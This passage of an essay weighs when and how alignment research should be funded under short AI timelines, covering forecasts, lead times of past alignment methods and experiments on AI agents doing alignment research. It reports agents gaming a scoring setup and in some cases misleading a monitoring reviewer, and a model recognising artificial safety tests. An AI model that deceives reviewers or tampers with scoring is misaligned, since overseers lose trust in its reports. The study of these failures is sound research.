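The budgets also differ greatly in scale. At their peaks, the bomb project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent of US economic output, and Lenfle describes the bomb project's resources as almost unlimited. In an average year, the bomb project spent more than a hundred times what the UK's Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

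Parallel work needs enough people as well as money. DuPont and other large companies lent the bomb project their engineers, and several Nobel Prize winners worked on it. An alignment funder may have only a small group of experienced researchers to draw on. If only ten people can do the work, and each of five approaches needs all ten for two years, running the approaches at once would leave two people on each, and all five would finish after ten years at best. Working through them one at a time would take no longer and might produce a success after two years. A funder in this position would have to train or recruit more researchers before parallel work could save time.

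## How much time forecasts leave and how long alignment research has taken

A funder needs a crash programme only if alignment research at its normal pace would probably not be finished before advanced AI arrives. To judge that, the funder needs to estimate the arrival hazard, which is the chance that advanced AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, and the lead time, which is how long the research takes. The funder can estimate the hazard from forecasts, though prominent ones differ by more than twenty years. The history of alignment research gives lead times for only a handful of ideas.

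### What each forecast dates

Few forecasters try to date the moment when new alignment research comes too late. They predict milestones that are easier to recognise. The AI Futures Project uses three:

- An *automated coder* is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives this definition.
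- A *superhuman AI researcher* is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made this their main milestone.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

An automated coder falls short of transformative AI. Humans would still choose the experiments, and a new alignment finding could still change how a company trained its next system. TED-AI comes closer to Ord's threshold of an AI that could take over the world if misaligned. But a funder's option might expire earlier, when a superhuman AI researcher appears. Lifland and colleagues warn that using a misaligned AI researcher to improve AI further would leave people in an extremely bad position, and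 by then human researchers might have little chance to correct the mistake.

Other forecasts are about different events. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when the first general AI system will appear, and their median answer in July 2026 was October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century.

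These definitions explain part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a survey that asked AI researchers two similar questions. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Metaculus probably gives an earlier date than the surveys partly because it needs a test that someone can check, and a narrow test is easier to pass. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training often disagree widely even when they use the same definition and data.

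Decades can pass between the first existence of a capability, its use in products, and its effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began using electricity. An economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore agree with an engineer who expects human-level AI in 2030. An alignment funder should plan around the engineer's date, because a dangerous system could do harm inside the company that built it before most people had used it.

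### From medians to hazards

If the hazard is constant, a forecaster's median implies a hazard of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years left until that median. Putting this hazard into the hurdle formula gives the break-even lead time. If the lead time is longer than that, the deadline raises the hurdle instead of lowering it.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Years left in mid-November 2026 | Hazard per year | Break-even lead time |
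|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 1.13 | 61% | 0.8 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 1.63 | 43% | 1.1 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 5.9 | 12% | 2.9 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than most professionals | 2050 | 23.6 | 2.9% | 5.5 years |

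The date in the top row is the middle of a range. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which corresponds to hazards of 38 to 93 percent a year and break-even lead times of 1.2 to 0.6 years. The second row uses the arrival of an automated coder as the deadline. That is too early, but the row shows what a median of mid-2028 for transformative AI would imply.

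The 2050 median also needs adjusting because it applies only if the technology arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent, which lowers the hazard to about 2.2 percent and raises the break-even lead time to six years.

The break-even times are illustrative, since they use the same 4 percent interest and payout rates and 20 percent volatility as before. At 40 percent volatility, they nearly double to 1.6, 2.1, 5.3 and 9.8 years, but their order stays the same. A two-year project is quick for a funder who expects AI in 2032, though not for one who expects it at the end of 2027.

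Assuming a constant hazard rate can also misrepresent what a forecaster believes. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an automated coder at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. A constant hazard of 27 percent a year fits his 2030 figure but implies 90 percent by 2035. To match both figures, the hazard must fall to about 14 percent a year after 2030, which gives slow research a better chance than the median suggests.

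### What waiting has taught forecasters

A funder might wait, hoping the deadline will become clearer. Past revisions to forecasts show what a funder could have learned by waiting so far.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | General AI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| AI researchers | Machines better than humans at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
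| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (November 2026) |

Company leaders have also shortened their forecasts. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in December 2025 that human-level AI could be five to ten years away. He now expects it in 2028 or 2029, although he admits he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology seriously.

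Metaculus forecasts show why waiting for such news is dangerous. Suppose that in 2020 a funder was considering a research direction with a lead time of ten years. The median forecast was 2070, so the funder appeared to have until 2060 to start, and waiting seemed almost harmless. By early 2026 the median was 2033, which meant the funder should have started by 2023. News that the deadline is further away doesn't have this drawback, because the funder still has time to act on it.

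Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move their date earlier next year, they should move it now. The long run of revisions to earlier dates therefore suggests that many forecasters were adjusting too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi makes this complaint about the latest round of revisions, which he thinks mostly corrected people's failure to update months before.

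Some revisions have moved forecasts later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how it might happen. By the start of 2026 he didn't expect even an automated coder until late 2029. He and his colleagues now think 2027 is likely after all. A funder who had waited since mid-2024 for him to settle on a date would now have roughly the original date, with less than half as much time left before it.

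The latest revision also shows how suddenly a forecast can change. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted when an automated coder would arrive from the length of tasks that AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's version of the last method tracks the gain from AI, meaning the speedup minus 1. It starts with AI making programmers at leading companies about twice as fast, a gain of 1, and has the gain double every five months. He thinks an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the forecast would be November 2027.

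All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a factor that high by November had been less than 4 percent.

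The new forecast also has weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say there may be errors in the modelling, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and those methods rely heavily on data from one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. Anthropic also withheld details that outsiders would need to check the result.

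In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from internal data at OpenAI and Google. He argues that real research tasks are messier than those in standard tests. On his reading, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on those tests implied.

Past accuracy helps somewhat in choosing between forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. This gives a funder some reason to doubt the 2050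 median. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overestimated progress on that year's tests, and argued that this shouldn't change their views much. It also points out that someone can predict test scores well and still expect advanced AI much later, if they think the tests are weak evidence of when it will arrive.

None of this settles when human-level AI will arrive. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record of predicting it, because it hasn't happened yet, and that forecasters have tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers checked the claims and citations. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a better forecast is valuable only if it changes a funder's mind considerably. The METR study probably changed some people's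 minds that much, but by then they thought they had about a year left, much as Ord had feared.

### Extending the deadline

The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a funder who expects a slowdown would need later dates. Several of the same forecasters are campaigning for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and suggestions for American regulation a month later. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes Plan A as global regulation that would delay the arrival of AI far more capable than humans from 2030 to 2040. Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

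For an alignment funder, such an agreement would move the expiry of the deferral option. Suppose the funder uses the hazard of 61 percent from the November forecast, and a direction needs five and a half years. Without a slowdown, the work has a 3 percent chance of finishing in time. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an agreement soon adds at least ten years. The chance of finishing rises to

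0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 1 = 23 percent

Almost nine tenths of that chance comes from the case where governments agree to a slowdown. A funder with very short timelines who pays for slow research is therefore mostly betting that they will.

This can be a reason to wait even when time is short. If the direction costs 10 and results that arrive in time would be worth 50, starting now is worth 0.23 × 50 − 10, or about 1.4. If the funder would know within a year whether there was an agreement, it could wait and pay only if there was one, which is worth 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8. Waiting loses little because an agreement would leave enough time for the whole project. The advantage would shrink if the pause were short or if the researchers found other jobs in the meantime.

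If the median forecast is October 2032, the same work already has a 53 percent chance of finishing. A 20 percent chance of an agreement raises this only to 62 percent, so the funder has much less reason to make its grant depend on what governments do.

A 20 percent chance may be too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. METR then found that Anthropic's own development was speeding up. A company can also abandon a voluntary slowdown.

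### How long three ideas took to reach AI companies

How long alignment research takes is easier to study than when advanced AI will arrive, because some alignment ideas have already gone from a first paper to commercial systems. Three of the best known are learning from human feedback, circuit-level interpretability and debate.

**Learning from human feedback.** In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers, and another learned to behave in ways the first would rate highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI applied the idea to language models in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020. After offering models trained this way in a trial version for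 more than a year, it made them the default in January 2022 for customers who build on its systems. The method took 4.6 years to go from first paper to default product.

**Circuit-level interpretability.** In a March 2020 paper, a group led by Chris Olah at OpenAI argued that researchers could work out what individual parts of a neural network do and how they combine, as when an image model detects a car from its wheels and windows. Researchers, many of them by then at Anthropic, extended the work to language models in 2021. By May 2024 they had identified millions of concepts inside one of the company's commercial models. In September 2025, 5.5 years after the first paper, Anthropic reported the first use of such methods in one of its pre-release safety assessments, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The assessment found internal signs that the model could recognise artificial tests, and suppressing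 these signs made the model somewhat more likely to misbehave. The methods still only supplemented ordinary tests.

**Debate.** In May 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. This might let people supervise systems that know more than they do. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59 to 89 percent. In 2020, researchers described how a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that its opponent couldn't find the flaw. Experiments in 2024 showed that debates between language models helped people answer questions about texts they hadn't read, and in 2025 AISI sketched how debate might support an argument that a system was safe. After eight and a half years, no company is publicly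 known to rely on debate for a system it has released.

The table compares these times with the forecasts, assuming a constant hazard and work that starts now. The one-year row is for comparison.

| Lead time | Median end of 2027 | Median mid-2028 | Median October 2032 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54% | 65% | 89% | 97% |
| 4.6 years, as for human feedback | 6% | 14% | 58% | 87% |
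| 5.5 years, as for interpretability | 3% | 10% | 53% | 85% |
| 8.5 years, as for debate so far | Under 1% | 3% | 37% | 78% |

The hurdle multiple for another idea that takes as long to develop as learning from human feedback did is 2.4 if the median forecast is October 2032, and 20 if it is the end of 2027. A funder who thinks a successful alignment method would be worth thousands of times its cost may still clear the higher hurdle, but should expect to be too late in 94 cases out of 100.

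Research that starts today might have shorter lead times than these. Part of the delay came from waiting for suitable models. When OpenAI and DeepMind ran their backflip experiment, no language model was good enough to hold a conversation, so nobody could have used the method to train a chatbot. Researchers now have such models. Extensions of an established method can also spread much faster. In December 2022, Anthropic described a way to replace much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI following written principles, and it released a chatbot trained that way three months later. Anthropic had the advantage of being both the inventor and the user of the method.

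The times may also be too short. They run from the first paper rather than the first funding, so they leave out the months researchers must have spent on the work before publishing. Learning from human feedback also made chatbots more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt it that many alignment methods would lack. And companies can adopt a method that doesn't solve the problem. They can train a model on human ratings and still not know what it will do on tasks where it is more capable than its raters.

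The largest distortion comes from counting only successes, because an idea that nobody adopts has no adoption date. The average for human feedback and interpretability is about five years. A better estimate also counts the years that unsuccessful ideas have spent waiting. If every idea had the same constant chance of adoption each year, the average wait would be the total number of years waited divided by the number of adoptions:

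(4.6 + 5.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 9.3 years

Adding one unadopted idea nearly doubles the estimate. Three famous examples are too few to establish a reliable average, but a funder that plans on five years is relying only on ideas that worked.

### Two programmes that stopped early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In 2014 it published a research agenda that focused on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Much of this work had to be done in sequence. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that a line of research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress, and it started looking for other plans. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed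 in time. Later that year it parted ways with its team working on the theory of agents.

MIRI kept going for nine years, then judged that the remaining steps would take longer than the time left. Its decision resembles that of a funder whose slow research direction no longer justifies more funding. MIRI now argues for an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, so it has moved from using the option to trying to postpone its expiry. Counting its 2014 agenda as another idea without an adoption date would raise the average wait to about 14 years. But MIRI was unusually pessimistic about both the difficulty of alignment and the time available, and a funder who disagreed could reasonably have kept supporting the same researchers.

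OpenAI's Superalignment team ended for a different reason. In July 2023, the company gave the team the goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than humans within four years, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team mainly planned to build an AI that could do alignment research itself. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

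The team's four years would have ended in July 2027, midway through the year in which the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher. The plan would therefore have left little room for delay even if OpenAI had kept its promises.

A funder should allow for this kind of failure when it estimates a lead time, because closing a team reduces the chance of success just as an earlier deadline would. At the 12 percent yearly arrival hazard implied by Metaculus, work that takes four years has a 63 percent chance of finishing in time. If the organisation doing the work also has a constant 15 percent yearly hazard of closing the team, the chance falls to 34 percent.

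Guaranteed funding for several years would lower that risk, but the funder could no longer stop after a disappointing first stage unless the guarantee depended on a test agreed in advance. An outside funder would still depend on the company if the research needed its models. When a team closes, some of its work survives, as it did when Leike moved to Anthropic to lead similar research.

### Which timelines deserve the most effort

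The comparison so far assumes that results are equally valuable whenever AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, questions this. It defines *leverage* as the expected effect of an effort in a given scenario, separate from the scenario's probability. People often argue for concentrating on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, because fewer people are prepared for them and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought replies that effort might achieve more if there is more time.

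The leverage of work to prevent a takeover, including alignment research, is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding four other problems, such as a few people seizing control of the world's resources or a war causing lasting damage.

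| Chance of avoiding the problem, in one researcher's estimates | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People in power with poor values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Failures to reflect or cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Each chance assumes that people have avoided the problems in the rows above it, so the last row is the product of the chances above it. Forethought gives 14 percent for 2045, but the figures multiply to 16 percent. On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. By the other researcher's figures, the difference is about 50 percent. Forethought worries that a sudden transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence.

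Someone should therefore concentrate on 2027 if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50 percent more in that scenario than in a 2035 one, before accounting for how likely the 2027 scenario is. For example, if they could cut the risk by 1 percentage point given a 2035 arrival, they would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points given a 2027 arrival. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Few other people could do their work at short notice, and on longer timelines governments and other donors might solve more of the problem without them.

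Forethought advises funders, by contrast, to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. It doubts that they could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, since new organisations need time to hire and train people. With longer timelines, funders can expand more gradually. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Funders might also have longer to pay AI systems to do research.

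The probability of each scenario can reverse this advice. Suppose a funder gives the 2027 scenario a 60 percent chance and the 2035 scenario 40 percent, and values the future 1.4 times as highly in the later one. A one-year project helps in both scenarios, so each point of risk it removes is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.16. A five-year project helps only in the later scenario, so each point it removes is worth 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. The five-year project must therefore reduce risk about twice as much to be worth the same.

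Forethought calls its numbers rough and says the same researchers might have reached a different ranking on another day. It puts more weight on the principle that a funder should also consider what happens if its work succeeds than on the numbers. It published in January 2026, before forecasters sharply revised their dates. Someone who now gives 2027 a much higher probability might accept all of Forethought's estimates of leverage and still focus most of their effort on 2027.

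Funders who concentrate on 2035 may still need to start work before the 2030s. Forethought points out that funders can't always postpone work for long timelines without losing something. If AI research became fully automated at the end of 2035, and funders knew this in advance, they would have to start work by the middle of 2030 on an idea that took as long as interpretability, and by the middle of 2027 on one that took as long as debate already has.

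## Waiting for AI systems to do the research

The lead times of past alignment ideas are a good guide only if research continues at its present speed. If AI systems could soon do years of research in a few months at a fraction of the cost, a funder might do better to keep its money until then. This is probably the strongest reason to wait, because the funder gains even if it learns nothing new about the research direction in the meantime. But AI good enough to do alignment research may arrive only shortly before transformative AI, since both depend on the same progress.

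### How falling costs change the hurdle

The hurdle formula has so far assumed that the cost of a research direction stays the same. Suppose it falls at a rate of *g* per year. The formula still gives the hurdle multiple as *b*/(*b* − 1), but the equation for *b* becomes

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ* + *g*)*b* − (*r* + *g* + *λ*) = 0

The first *g* appears because the ratio of value to cost now rises faster, and the second because the gain at any given ratio shrinks as the cost falls. A funder who starts when a direction is worth twice its cost gains 10 if the cost is 10, but only 5 if the cost has fallen to 5.

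The table uses the same interest rate, payout rate and volatility as before, and leaves out the lead time.

| Yearly fall in cost | No deadline | Arrival hazard of 20% | Arrival hazard of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Falling costs raise the multiple of its cost that a research direction must be worth to justify starting now, while a chance of losing the option lowers it. With these inputs, the two effects cancel when the annual rates are equal, leaving the multiple at 2. A funder whose direction is worth three times its cost should start at once if costs are steady. It should wait if costs are falling by 20 percent a year and there is no deadline, but start at once if there is also a 20 percent chance per year of losing the option.

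### AI labour that arrives a year before the deadline

AI may also make research much faster, and the change may come suddenly. Suppose a research direction is worth 30 units of money if finished in time, and people need three years and 10 units to complete it. AI systems could do the same work in six months for 2 units, but they become available only a year before transformative AI.

If transformative AI were certain to arrive in five years, people would have to start the research within two years, while AI systems could start up to two and a half years later, four and a half years from now. But the funder can't use AI systems until the end of the fourth year, which leaves only six months to start. A grant process as slow as the one the Alignment Project applicant described would take almost four of those months.

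Now suppose nobody knows the date. AI labour arrives at a constant hazard of 20 percent a year, and transformative AI follows exactly one year later. Three-year work that people begin today is finished in time if AI labour is at least two years away, which has a probability of 67 percent. Let *a* be the chance that AI systems turn out to be capable of this kind of research. The funder has three plans:

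- **People only:** 0.67 × 30 − 10 = 10.1
- **Wait for AI:** 30*a* − 2
- **Start with people, and add AI if they would be late:** 30 × (0.67 + 0.33*a*) − 10 − 0.33 × 2

| Chance *a* that AI can do the work | People only | Wait for AI | People, with AI as a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.1 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 10.1 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| 75% | 10.1 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| 100% | 10.1 | 28.0 | 19.3 |

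Waiting is the best plan if *a* is above 57 percent. If the results would be worth 300 instead of 30, *a* has to be above 96 percent, because the money saved by waiting is trivial compared with what would be lost if AI can't do the work. A funder who thinks alignment research is worth many times its cost should therefore rely on AI labour alone only if AI is almost certain to be good enough.

The example also assumes a guaranteed year between AI labour and transformative AI. If the gap instead averages a year, with a constant hazard, six-month work has a 61 percent chance of finishing in time even if it begins on the first day. Starting three months late reduces that to 47 percent.

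### Experiments in which agents beat researchers

The choice depends heavily on *a*, and recent experiments give some idea of its size. The experiments use AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks such as writing and running code.

An early experiment at Anthropic studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for people supervising AI that knows more than they do. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the difference between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. Agents running Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*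 that automating this kind of research was already practical. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains, which were made on the models used to develop the method, vanished in production.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested for this problem more thoroughly. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would improve a small open model:

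1. Other agents first surveyed the published research.
2. Each of the five agents proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or imitating a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests.
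5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score combined the benchmarks so that an agent couldn't succeed by improving just one. If a method closed 40 percent of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 10 percent on another, its score was the square root of 0.4 × 0.1, or 20 percent. If it made no progress on any one test, it scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

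For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the trained models nearly always behaved better in simulated conversations. But the faults did not disappear. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their system mattered, the agents closed less than a third of the gap.

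For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. At those rates, one proposal could cost up to $1,200, and five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of training the models.

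The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would still score about 8 points above average.

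The team also tried a case closer to what a developer would need, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a test covering the ten faults. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

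Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the team warns that an AI more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring.

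### An experiment in which the researchers rejected the results

Training a model to score better on a benchmark is unusually easy to automate, because an agent can find out within an hour whether an idea worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder task, answering the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

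One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agents' papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents also began with hypotheses similar to those the researchers had first considered.

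The agents' judgement was much weaker. They dropped promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. In the study of personas, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both runs left more than half of their model-use budget unspent, so extra money would probably not have helped.

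Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. The team has released most of the material so that other experts can judge it.

In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents improved results on scientific benchmarks, the best by an average of 10.4 percent. Many of their changes were adjustments to settings and model designs. But even the best agents were far from reliable in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover scientific findings from start to finish.

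### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies can see how much their own researchers use AI, but they have a commercial interest in reporting impressive figures. Anthropic's claim that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's code is self-reported, as is OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model doesn't mention this contribution.

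Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites a public benchmark in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and check the results. The systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a known result is a useful skill for a researcher, but it doesn't require choosing what to research.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

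The same limit applies to the earlier example, in which AI reduces three years of work to six months. Even if AI does its part instantly, the work left for people must take no more than six months. A research direction that needs a year of human judgement would miss the deadline if none of that work began before AI labour arrived.

### Which alignment research the evidence covers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is good. His categories help explain why the experiments had such different results.

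| Kind of research | How people judge it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | Run the test | Agents beat researchers' untested proposals |
| Open-ended experiments | Interpret the results and test the interpretation | Agents did the engineering, but reviewers rejected both papers |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Neither experiment tested this |

Chen and colleagues' results cover faults that people have already identified and learned to measure, not faults that nobody has noticed or that appear only when systems work independently for days. The team didn't check whether the improvements would persist after further training on other tasks. Open-ended alignment experiments, such as finding out why a model behaves deceptively, are more like Kirgis and colleagues' tasks. Conceptual research includes arguments that a whole system is safe and theories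 of how AI systems form goals.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) explains why success on measurable tasks may not extend to tasks that can't be measured. It focuses on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train an AI on people's approval of its research, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test of scheming "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

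Even if each study is sound, combining many of them into a safety assessment is difficult because they may share a hidden flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that they all rely on a false assumption that would make every test miss the system, the chance that all five miss it is at least 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow when copies of the same model do much of the research.

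They conclude that developers could be confident in a dangerous system even if the AI that assessed it did not intend to deceive them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here developers might release the system before that happens. This lowers *a* in a way that is hard for a funder to observe, since research done by AI systems could look successful and be wrong.

### Automating the research that people can check

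Carlsmith is nevertheless hopeful about automation. His first target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and may be much easier. It could then do the remaining research much faster than people could.

He proposes starting with work that experiments can check. Many AI systems could test ways of supervising AI, examine models' internal computations and study how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. The results might show people how far to trust AI with conceptual research. He thinks building the first AI system that can do alignment research may not require major conceptual advances, though he doesn't rule out that it will.

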